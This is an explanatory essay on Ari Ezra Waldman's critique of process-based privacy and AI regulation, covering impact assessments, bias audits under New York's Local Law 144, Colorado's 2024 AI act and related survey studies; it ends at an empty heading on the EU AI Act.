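# Ari Ezra Waldman's critique of compliance-based AI governance: impact assessments, audits and the alternatives

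## Waldman's account of corporate compliance and the field studies behind it

Ari Ezra Waldman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, argues that laws requiring companies to document, assess and audit their own conduct tend to serve the companies, which get a file to show the regulator, and do little for the people the laws should protect. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) presented the claim to a general audience, saying that companies were following rules superficially while continuing business as usual. Waldman trained in law and sociology, as UC Irvine School of Law's *Ari Waldman* records, and much of his evidence comes from talking to people who do compliance work. He developed the argument in privacy law, and Waldman (2019), *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, extends it to decisions that software makes.

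The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of legal duty. A process rule requires a company to follow a procedure, such as writing an assessment, keeping records or appointing an officer. An example is Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and requires a company to write an assessment before it uses personal data in ways that carry a high risk to people's rights. A substantive rule defines the duty by its result. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and on paper an employer who discriminates has broken it, whatever procedures the employer has adopted.

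An impact assessment, such as the one Article 35 calls for, is a written study of the harm that a system or a use of data is likely to do and the steps to address it. The company that wants to go ahead usually writes it. An audit checks conduct against a standard, but the word covers very different practices. In a self-audit, the company does the checking, or commissions and controls it. In an independent test, people whom the maker neither controls nor selects examine the system itself.

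In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman (2022) found that Congress and states with opposing politics were converging on a single model for new privacy laws. The model gives individuals some rights over their data and leaves the rest to compliance processes inside companies. He thought the agreement odd, since scholars generally considered the model risky for the United States.

### Legal endogeneity

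Waldman took his theory from the socio-legal scholar Lauren Edelman. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman asked why so much racial and sex inequality survived in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. One reason, which she documented, is that courts had come to accept employers' internal arrangements as evidence that they obeyed the law, even when they still failed to hire or promote minorities. She called this process legal endogeneity, in which regulated organisations shape what a law means and courts then accept their version. Waldman sets out her account in stages in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

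The account begins with a vague statute, Title VII, which does not define discrimination or set out how a court should recognise an employer who complies. Personnel managers, in-house lawyers and consultants have to turn it into instructions. Because they work for the employer, they tend to frame the law as a risk of lawsuits and to see their task as reducing that risk rather than reducing discrimination.

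They then create anti-discrimination policies, diversity offices, grievance procedures, training courses and files. Edelman calls these structures symbolic because they resemble legal forms and draw authority from that resemblance. Some of them work, and a policy that managers enforce can change a workplace. But a company can also write a policy and never enforce it, appoint a diversity officer with no power, or run a review board that rejects every complaint. Symbolic compliance refers to policies, offices and documents that signal obedience to a law without achieving its aim.

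Compliance structures spread because compliance professionals meet at conferences and copy one another. Organisations also come to apply the law through these structures from day to day. An employee with a complaint goes to the diversity officer, who may pass it to an in-house panel that looks like a court but offers few of its protections. Edelman calls this managerialization. Waldman, following the legal scholar Julie Cohen, ties it to the broader practice of managerialism, which puts efficiency and low corporate risk above other values in running an organisation and responding to law.

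Judges are the last group to be influenced, and at first they merely mention that an employer has a grievance procedure. Later they treat the procedure as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and eventually some accept its existence as sufficient evidence that none did. The Supreme Court encouraged this shift. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it refused to hold that a grievance procedure alone shields an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it established a defence that let an employer escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies available.

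Title VII is a substantive ban, but employers and courts together made it work much like a process rule. Waldman attributes the damage to the combination of a vague standard and a procedural way to escape it, not to vagueness alone. One can also infer from this history, though Waldman does not put it this way, that a statutory prohibition does little if courts accept procedures as proof that a company has obeyed it.

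### Inside the technology companies

Waldman's own evidence comes from the technology industry. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. Of the technologists, the article draws on those who had worked for high-tech companies.

Many of them thought privacy meant either security or giving users notice. Nine equated it with encryption. Eleven remembered privacy coming up only during their first days on the job, in one case as a five-minute talk. Fifteen found it hard in practice to take users' needs into account, and several had never met a privacy officer. The lawyers were hardly closer to the products, and few spoke to their clients' engineers. One partner said she wrote privacy policies for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection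 agency, because nobody else read them.

The most concrete case is Google, which created a privacy team in 2010 and liked to point to its size. Former employees said the team worked more like a separate department, clearing products at the end of the design process and asking mainly whether anyone could hack them. Three of them sensed that the team did not want to get in the way. One recalled a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

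The interviews describe two different problems. At Google, a procedure existed but had become a formality. At many other companies, the engineers had never heard of a checklist or an assessment. An engineer from a large sharing-economy company told Waldman that such tools "would have been great" and could have helped the team avoid some problems, and Waldman presents this answer as typical of a plurality of his interviewees. Taken at face value, it supports more process, or at least process that reaches the people who build the product. Waldman also reports that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at incorporating privacy into design.

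*Privacy Law's False Promise* turns from engineers to the compliance industry. Waldman went to conferences, followed webinars and product demonstrations, surveyed and interviewed software vendors, and talked to privacy professionals and in-house lawyers. A risk and compliance executive in New York told him that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals he interviewed agreed. Staff at three major US technology companies said checklists were a common tool, and outside vendors sold ready-made ones. The trade association's directory of privacy technology vendors grew from 51 entries in 2017 to 192 in 2018.

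Few of these people sound cynical, and Waldman warns in *Industry Unbound* (2021) that stories of good versus evil are rarer in reality than in fiction. "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses," said a former chief privacy officer in Chicago, who expected a chief executive to sideline any officer who went too far. Waldman asks whether such offices amount to marketing gimmicks, and whether the GDPR can work when it relies on them for interpretation and monitoring.

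A log that a company keeps to defend itself against lawsuits is weak evidence of bad conduct, because a company that obeys the law also needs records, and the GDPR requires them. Waldman's material on the FTC's privacy assessments is stronger evidence because it comes from documents. Under a 2011 settlement, Google had to submit an assessment by a qualified, independent outsider roughly every two years. The first report found Google's privacy controls effective, but Waldman notes that the evidence cited in the redacted public version was Google's own answers and management's description of its privacy programme. In a proper audit, the auditor reviews the evidence and reaches conclusions independently of the company. Although an outsider signed the Google report, it was much closer to a self-audit than to an independent test. Facebook operated under a similar order, and Waldman, citing the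 FTC's 2019 complaint against the company, writes that it was able to lie routinely in its assessments because they relied on its officers' word.

Waldman had less evidence on impact assessments themselves. He cites an industry journal that treats them mainly as a way to limit exposure to GDPR fines. He also warns that they can turn into paper trails, but this is a claim about what may happen. His evidence for the final stage of Edelman's sequence is also thin. The FTC had mentioned a private privacy seal in one complaint, and it measured data security against industry standards. But it also sued the seal's issuer for failing to recertify companies every year, which does not show deference. Waldman concedes that it was too early to judge and that the process in privacy law was incomplete.

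### The chief privacy officers' version

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier given a much more positive account of corporate privacy work. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed leading chief privacy officers, the executives who run privacy programmes, in the United States and several European countries. They compared their findings with a 1994 study of seven American companies by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith, who found that few gave privacy any attention and none gave it serious resources. Two decades later, the officers described the law as a minimum and themselves as stewards of their customers' data. Some had placed privacy staff inside business units or built checkpoints and impact assessments into product design. They credited the change to FTC enforcement, state laws on data-breach notification, and pressure from advocates and the press.

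Both accounts start from the fact that American privacy law was vague and left a great deal to professionals inside the company. Edelman would expect those professionals to narrow the law's requirements, but Bamberger and Mulligan found that they had used their discretion to go beyond them.

Breach-notification laws, one of the causes the officers named, also complicate a general case against process. They require a company to tell people that their data has leaked but need not set any level of security, which makes them closer to process rules than to substantive ones. A plausible explanation for their effect, inferred from the officers' account rather than stated in it, is that customers and reporters read the notices, whereas an internal assessment may have no reader outside the firm.

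Waldman does not dispute the interviews, but he argues that chief privacy officers set policy without designing products, and that the engineers who design them had mostly not absorbed the officers' view. For example, Snapchat, the app for disappearing messages, at first stored videos in unprotected space on users' phones, and the first release of the game Pokémon Go took full access to players' Google accounts. He concludes that the officers' programme was real but not yet "fully realized", and blames muddled theories of privacy, lax law, and engineering teams that were isolated and lacked diversity.

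This answer is reasonable and probably right for some companies, but it is not decisive. It does not show that the engineers Waldman studied worked for the officers Bamberger and Mulligan had met, and an engineer who never saw the privacy team may have worked on a product that the team had already shaped through someone else.

More interviews of the same kind would not settle the matter. They can show how a legal duty becomes a ticked box, who ticks it and why a conscientious person might go along, but not how often this happens. Waldman says that his 2018 sample does not represent technologists in general. He estimates that about a third of it came from snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests the next, and he found others at conferences and through a mailing list. Bamberger and Mulligan also used snowball sampling, among people already known as leaders in the field, who were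 unlikely to come from neglected privacy offices. Eleven out of thirteen is a high proportion of the people interviewed, but it is not a failure rate for the industry. Estimating that rate would require a sample of companies that were not chosen for their willingness to talk, and some measure of what happened to users' data.

### Trust and safety teams

Waldman has since extended his account beyond privacy in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (*Emory Law Journal*, 2026), written with Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Trust and safety is the industry's name for the teams that try to keep nudity, graphic violence and hate speech off online platforms. In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) explains that Citron and Waldman recount the profession's history and use organisational theory to predict where it is heading.

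In 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely freed platforms from liability for what their users post, without specifying how to moderate it. Companies built their own rules and teams, watched their competitors, and responded to pressure from users, journalists and advertisers. Citron and Waldman's main finding is that the profession's recent troubles come partly from cost-cutting and partly from a shift towards proving compliance, driven by new laws and the habits of the people and organisations in the field. They fear that companies will "replace action with paperwork" under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and they read the growing market in compliance tools as an early sign of this.

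Jackson finds the history compelling but doubts the diagnosis. In 2025 Meta rolled back its hate-speech rules, and Jackson traces harms of that period, such as AI spam and violent hate speech, to companies that seemed not to care about the consequences, rather than to too much attention to regulatory forms. On this view, social pressure and the threat of regulation were mainly responsible for the good years, and Citron and Waldman bring politics into their account too late. They could reply that paperwork makes such a retreat easier, since a platform can file its reports while it loosens its rules. A history of the profession cannot test that reply, because it is a claim about what regulators notice.

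Their remedies include a union that would give safety staff some protection when they say no to an employer, and an amendment to Section 230 along the lines of the proposed Intimate Privacy Protection Act, which would require platforms to set up reporting and takedown procedures for cyberstalking, intimate images and realistic digital forgeries. Jackson points out that the draft is vaguer than the Digital Services Act and would still oblige companies to create extensive procedures to show compliance. Edelman blamed the same combination of a vague statute and compliance procedures for the fate of Title VII.

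## Impact assessments and self-audits: the argument and the survey experiments

By 2019 software was evaluating teachers, approving loans, allocating police officers and deciding who qualified for government benefits, and legal scholars had proposed many ways to keep it in check. In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman reviewed about ten of these proposals and found that all of them relied on procedure. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued for a right to an explanation, which would tell people how developers had built a model. Tal Zarsky wanted more transparency, because people harmed by an algorithm have a right to understand why. Michael Froomkin, Meg Leta Jones and others wanted to keep a human in the loop who could check or overrule the machine. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, recommended algorithmic impact assessments.

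Waldman sees why these ideas appeal. To hold anyone liable for a harm, a court has to know what happened, what the defendant did to prevent it and whether that was reasonable. Records and explanations help to answer those questions. The legal scholar Tom Tyler had also shown that people more readily accept decisions by the police and the courts, even unfavourable ones, when the procedure is fair and they get a hearing.

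Waldman thinks the main problem with automated decision-making is managerialism, which he sees as the reason companies and governments automate decisions. If the main problem were opacity, error and bias, the rules that hold human decision-makers to account would work for software too, with a few changes. But he expects companies to bring the same managerialism to any safeguard they run. He would therefore rely on independent tests of the code, and would not let a company use its own assessments, audits or checklists to prove that its system is fair.

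The proposals differ more than his grouping suggests. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out AI Now's plan for public agencies, not companies. Before committing to a system, an agency would assess it, publish the assessment and invite comments. It would also have to let outside researchers examine the system once it was in use, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. The paper contrasts this with assessments under the GDPR, which companies need not publish and which involve no outside researchers.

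One of their examples shows why publication matters. The data analysis company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After the system came to light, the mayor's office declined to renew the contract. Waldman describes the plan in one sentence, which mentions documenting and assessing a system's fairness, and his criticism fits that part best. Access for outside researchers is close to what he recommends.

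### Two ways for a procedure to fail

Waldman's first reason for expecting failure comes from Edelman's account of legal endogeneity. He accepts that an assessment can identify risks, compare alternatives and record why a company chose one of them. But the company can later use the same document to defend itself against people who say the system harmed them. Putting a human in the loop is no more reliable as a safeguard, since that person's power depends on how the company sets up the job.

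Suppose a supermarket chain wants software to rank job applicants. Software cannot directly measure whether someone is a "good employee", so the engineers choose something measurable, such as how long a person is likely to stay, and train the model on the records of past staff. Before the launch, the compliance team writes an impact assessment that is accurate throughout. The team notes that replacing staff is expensive and that the model does not use applicants' sex or race. It also reports that in a trial the model recommended women less often than men, partly because many women in the old records had left to care for children. The team judges the gap tolerable and adds that a recruiter will review every ranking.

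A woman the chain rejected then sues. The chain's lawyers produce the assessment to show that the company considered the risk and took reasonable steps. If the judge accepts it as evidence of fair treatment, as some judges accepted grievance procedures in Title VII cases, the assessment will have protected the chain without helping her.

The second reason, which does not depend on a lawsuit, is that when a law treats documentation as an end in itself, Waldman argues, the paperwork passes for compliance and hides the values that the law should protect. Users and policymakers may then stop pressing for stronger measures because they think the problem is solved. In the supermarket's case, the regulator would list the chain as compliant. A legislator might drop a bill to forbid hiring tools with such a large gap because the law already required assessments, and the chain would go on using the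 same model.

Waldman borrows this second point from Paul Butler's criticism of *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court required states to provide lawyers for criminal defendants too poor to pay for one. In *Poor People Lose*, Butler (2013) observes that the American imprisonment rate rose from about 126 per 100,000 people in 1960 to 504 in 2008, and that most people charged with crimes are poor. He argues that poor defendants lose because police, prosecutors and lawmakers target them, and that better lawyers would do little to change this. He claims that *Gideon* gave the criminal justice system a "veneer of impartiality and respectability" and weakened political resistance to it, though he does not say that the ruling caused the rise in imprisonment. Waldman thinks procedural rules could do the same for discriminatory algorithms.

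The analogy makes the danger easy to understand, but it is weak evidence that the danger is common. Imprisonment could have risen just as fast if *Gideon* had had no effect on politics. Butler also acknowledges scholars who think legal rights can strengthen a movement, among them Kimberlé Crenshaw, who credits the civil rights movement with mobilising Black Americans and generating new demands. A lawyer can also matter a great deal to the individual defendant. Butler cites a study of Philadelphia murder cases in which public defenders reduced their clients' conviction rate by 19% and the probability of a life sentence by 62%, compared with court-appointed lawyers.

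*Gideon* at least gave the defendant a lawyer, whereas the supermarket's assessment gives the rejected applicant no advocate, so in this respect the comparison makes assessments look more protective than they are. A right to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision would be closer to what *Gideon* offered.

### What the public thinks of the safeguards

Waldman ended the 2019 essay by calling for research on when people are willing to accept algorithms' decisions. He then did some of that research with Kirsten Martin of the University of Notre Dame. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman 2022, *Journal of Business Ethics*) used factorial vignettes, which are short invented stories whose details a computer varies at random. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's judgments.

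In one possible vignette, a program decides whom a company hires by predicting who will succeed, and an applicant does not get a job at a grocery store. The program turns out to have relied partly on race, and the applicant learns that a review board hears appeals. Respondents rated their agreement that "this decision is legitimate" on a slider that ran from −100 to +100, with the numbers hidden.

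Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each survey had between 384 and 538 respondents, and together they produced about 113,000 ratings. The decisions concerned advertisements, music recommendations, the removal of videos, hiring and insurance claims. Depending on the survey, the vignettes also varied the outcome, the information the program used and the safeguard. Four surveys included safeguards, and the table shows how each safeguard changed the rating compared with a simple notice that a computer had made the decision.

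| Safeguard | No other details | Outcome given | Extra input given | Outcome and extra input given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5* | +8.3* | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | −3.0* | +3.0* | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Professional overseeing the system | −6.5* | −0.4 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6* | −4.6* | −1.8 | −2.0 |

*Points on the 200-point scale. The extra input was the person's online activity, their race or the day of the week. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).*

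Impact assessments never did better than notice, and in two of the four surveys they did worse. Martin and Waldman had predicted the opposite, expecting stronger procedures to earn higher ratings. However, respondents read only vignettes saying that the organisation "did an impact assessment", with nothing about what the assessment found or changed. The surveys therefore measured how people respond to hearing that an assessment exists, not whether a good assessment improves a system.

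Appeals did better, especially when the outcome was bad. Decisions with a bad outcome averaged −4.1 when the vignette mentioned no safeguard and 17.9 when it mentioned an appeal. Decisions with a good outcome hardly changed, from 33.2 to 35.8. An appeal therefore closed more than half of the gap between good and bad outcomes. This complicates any general case against process, because an appeal is also a procedure, and respondents distinguished it from an assessment.

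When respondents learned that a program had used race, the average rating of a good outcome fell from 33.2 to −34.2, and an appeal raised it only to −24.6. Using the day of the week, which is arbitrary but hardly offensive, also lowered ratings sharply. Martin and Waldman concluded that policymakers should consider substantive limits on the information algorithms use and the purposes they serve, rather than procedural safeguards. The size of the effect supports their conclusion, as far as public opinion goes. But the vignettes told respondents that race had played a part, which a rejected applicant would rarely know unless someone had examined the system.

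Waldman and Martin's companion study, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, also appeared in 2022, in *Big Data & Society*. It covered government decisions about repairing potholes, funding schools, sending out police patrols, providing health services and granting parole. One group of 294 people rated decisions by a program, and another group of 305 rated decisions by humans. The vignettes varied the source of the data and the share of wrong decisions, from 10% to 50%. Those about the program also varied the safeguard, which was a notice, a professional overseeing the decisions or nothing. Waldman and Martin did not test assessments or appeals.

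Notice raised the program's rating by 23 points compared with no safeguard, and human oversight added another 11. Oversight helped most with parole and policing and made no significant difference for potholes. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the program's rating by about 11 points and that of human decision-makers by about 15. In the surveys about companies, by contrast, oversight did no better than notice, and in one it did worse. The studies differed in too many ways to say why their results for oversight don't match.

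In both papers, the ratings measure what people think of a decision, not whether anything protects them from harm. The government study varied the error rate and the safeguard independently. A program that wrongly kept 30% of prisoners in jail earned a better rating when a professional oversaw it, even though it made just as many mistakes. Appeals in the other study went to an internal review board, and respondents heard nothing about whether the board ever reversed a decision. Such a board could be as weak as the in-house panels Edelman described.

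The success of appeals may mean that people reasonably value a chance to correct a mistake, in which case some procedures deserve more credit than Waldman's essay gives them. Or it may mean that the mere mention of a board makes a bad decision look acceptable, as his second reason predicts. The findings on impact assessments are harder to reconcile with that reason. If hearing about an assessment does not reassure the public, then it must be mainly judges, regulators and legislators who mistake an assessment for success. This is an inference from the results, as the surveys did not sample those groups separately.

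### Selbst's defence of assessments

Selbst, who appears on Waldman's list for the right to an explanation, carefully defends impact assessments for private companies in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He says they should make developers think about harm while the design is still easy to change, and leave a record that courts and policymakers can use later.

Selbst's discussion of hiring shows how the supermarket's file could help the woman who sued. He argues that, in practice, liability under American discrimination law depends on whether the employer was at fault. If a tool disadvantages women, the employer can reply that it serves a business need, and the case may then depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. An applicant can hardly show that one did without knowing what the employer tried. Suppose the engineers had also tested a model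 that predicted performance reviews, found a smaller gap between men and women, and rejected it to save money. If the law required the supermarket to record this, the record would become evidence against it.

Selbst concedes much of Waldman's first reason. He expects the profit motive and the fear of liability to distort assessments, and thinks assessments will lead only companies with a sense of social obligation to design better systems. But he argues the record can be useful even when compliance is incomplete, because policymakers still know too little about which design choices cause which harms, and companies hold that knowledge. He also hopes good habits will spread, because firms in an industry tend to copy one another. But Edelman used the same tendency to explain how symbolic compliance spread, so copying alone gives no reason to expect improvement.

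This is a good answer to part of the first reason. A company does not fully control what a document means once a regulator or an opponent in court can read it. But this only helps if someone outside the company can get the document and the company has written down something worth reading. A lawyer who worries about the rejected applicant's lawsuit may advise the engineers not to test the second model. The regulator then learns nothing about that model, where information would have been most useful. Hiring outside assessors may not solve this. Selbst expects them to depend financially on the companies they assess, which would make their work close to a self-audit.

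He acknowledges that he leaves Waldman's second reason mostly unanswered. He calls assessments a second-best policy, accepts that they might be a mistake if reformers have only one chance to pass a law, and thinks facial recognition calls for stronger action immediately. But he argues that legislators who skip the information-gathering stage will write rules with unintended consequences and meet more resistance from industry. The remaining political disagreement is whether a law on assessments makes a later substantive law more or less likely. *Gideon* can illustrate one answer but cannot settle the question.

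### When compliance work becomes cheap

Selbst's first purpose requires people to do the thinking that an assessment calls for, but AI may soon do much of the work for them. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) argues that AI will push the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. He includes the cost of paperwork and due diligence, even for work that used to need human judgment, but not the cost of changing a product or practice. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, he excludes the expense of finding other ways to investigate crimes.

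Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, reviews the duties in the EU AI Act and finds that most involve reading, summarising and writing documents, which language models do well. He also cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. He welcomes this automation because companies could no longer oppose a rule by complaining about the cost of compliance. But he warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write laws too complex for people to understand.

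The implications for Waldman's argument have to be inferred. If the supermarket chain can produce its assessment in a few minutes, the file is weaker evidence of how seriously anyone considered the risk, and a judge who gives it weight makes a bigger mistake. That strengthens Waldman's first reason. Faster assessments might also serve Selbst's second purpose, because regulators could demand much more detailed records without imposing a large expense.

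Ohm makes an exception for rules that require people to deal with one another, such as review by an oversight committee or consultation with the public, which he says no company can fully automate. The exception covers the public comments in AI Now's plan and, by the same logic, its reviews by outside researchers, but not the agency's self-assessment. Substantive rules would also still require most of the effort they do now. If the law forbade the gap between men and women in the supermarket's rankings, the chain would still have to build a better model or go back to reading the applications.

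## Audit and assessment laws in operation: New York City, Colorado and the European Union

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. If the supermarket chain recruited in the city, the law would require an audit before the chain's software could rank applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. In 2024 Colorado passed a law built around impact assessments, and the European Union adopted its AI Act, under which companies assess many of their own systems.

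In *The New Privacy Law*, Waldman counted eleven comprehensive privacy proposals in Congress and forty in the states over three years, almost all based on the same compliance model. In *Civil Society and the Crisis of Privacy Law* (2025), he reconstructed how advocacy groups helped draft a federal bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and argued that their choices left it ill-suited to AI. Applying his prediction to the New York, Colorado and EU laws is an inference from his general argument.

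### What a New York audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using automated software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

Most of the auditor's task is arithmetic. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's selection rate to get the impact ratio. If the software selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60.

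Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60, keep using the software and comply with the city's law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law is therefore a process rule, but it is more demanding than a duty to write an assessment because someone has to count outcomes for real applicants.

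In the city's own worked example, the result depends heavily on which applicants are counted. The software selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the software rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.80. When the example divides applicants by race and sex together, only Native American women fall below 0.80, with a ratio of 0.789. The rules let an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these women, since there are only 17 of them.

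Missing data matters in real audits too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and showed that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule when applicants of unknown race or sex are taken into account.

Audits of software that scores applicants use a different test, which compares the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit does not detect this. Gerchick and colleagues likewise criticise the audits for using metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

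In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) objects more broadly to the "reduction to numbers" that technical experts prefer when they advise on systems embedded in social life. New York's audits are an example, though some of their faults come from choosing the wrong number, and a better rule could fix those.

### Few audits, mostly flattering

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they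 could not see notices sent only to applicants.

These figures do not prove widespread violations, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one needs an audit, and outsiders cannot tell which. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing audit may mean that the employer has broken the law or that it has no duty to publish one.

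Symbolic compliance requires a document, so neither possibility qualifies. An employer that ignores the law has failed to comply, and employers could also ignore a ban on biased software if nobody enforced it. Evidence for Waldman's prediction must come from the employers that did publish.

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined in posted audits, only nine were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the audit industry told researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.80. Wright and colleagues' data are what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but they do not prove it.

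This partly contradicts Waldman's first reason for distrusting process, that a company can use its paperwork to defend itself in court. Selbst hoped that compulsory records would become useful evidence, and New York employers that withhold their audits presumably fear that the audits will be used against them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and suggest that a lawyer might reasonably consider it a smaller risk than a federal discrimination case.

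Waldman's second reason, that paperwork makes people think the problem is solved, fits the law's early reception better. News outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law did not require this. The effect did not last, at least in the press. Gerchick and colleagues also cite later coverage that called the law largely a failure.

### The auditors' view

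For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Those who knew how the law came about said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of the tools it covers. In comments on the final rules, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, but industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. Edelman described employers interpreting a vague statute after it passed, whereas in New York companies also helped set the law's limits before it took effect.

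The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios, while others prepared clients for an audit or advised them on reducing bias. In a few early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer's company, which the final rules do not allow. Even when the auditor is an outside firm, the employer or vendor chooses and pays it, so the audit is not fully independent.

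Auditors also depended on vendors for data, and vendors often resisted. One auditor said the city's guidance on sampling was so limited that a dishonest auditor could pick rows "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed that half were women because about half the national population is, which would make any impact ratio based on that data useless for assessing the software.

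Some companies did learn from the exercise. The auditor who worried about sampling compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief: they first claimed they must have sent the wrong data, and eventually accepted the results. The auditor also thought the law had made clients think harder about responsible AI. Wright and colleagues heard from one employer that had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, and they consider this kind of internal rethinking the most likely way for the law to bring about change. Such rethinking is a benefit of a process rule, though nobody can tell from published audits how common it is.

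### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, writing for a firm that sells bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

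The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 had published audits, so the companies with these problems had appeared to comply. This is New York's closest example of the failure Waldman describes, in which a regulator accepts documents that deserved more scrutiny. But a shortage of staff could have produced the same result, and the department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints.

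Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found the law permits proactive enforcement. The statute provides for penalties and court action but does not mention investigations. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, including closer checks of published audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Much of the work of finding violations therefore falls to job applicants, who can rarely tell whether the law covers an employer's software.

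Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would turn Local Law 144 into a substantive rule, but it would not be enough on its own, because employers would have an even stronger reason to claim that their software falls outside the law or to choose favourable data.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This substantive duty was vague on its own, but a company that followed the act's procedures gained a rebuttable presumption that it had met the duty. For companies using the systems, the procedures included a risk-management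 programme, a yearly impact assessment and notices to the people affected.

The design closely resembles what happened under Title VII, except that Colorado's legislators wrote the procedural defence into the statute from the start. Waldman's criticism therefore probably applies here with particular force. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, could still have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that a company had ignored its own test results. The act also gave people reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. An appeal was the safeguard that did best in Martin and Waldman's surveys.

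The legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026 and then changed it through Senate Bill 26-189. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how legislators design such laws than as evidence of what companies do under them.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025, makes the opposite objection to laws of this type, arguing that assessments burden useful systems. An employer has to pay for the paperwork even if its software is fair, and may give up a good tool to avoid the trouble. The New York employer that stopped using its tools in the city could be an example. Whether applicants lost anything depends on whether the software was fairer than the recruiters who took over, and Local Law 144 doesn't require audits of recruiters. Ball's objection is compatible with Waldman's, since an assessment can be expensive and still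 protect nobody. If Ohm is right that AI will make compliance very cheap, that will weaken Ball's objection more than Waldman's.

### The EU AI Act

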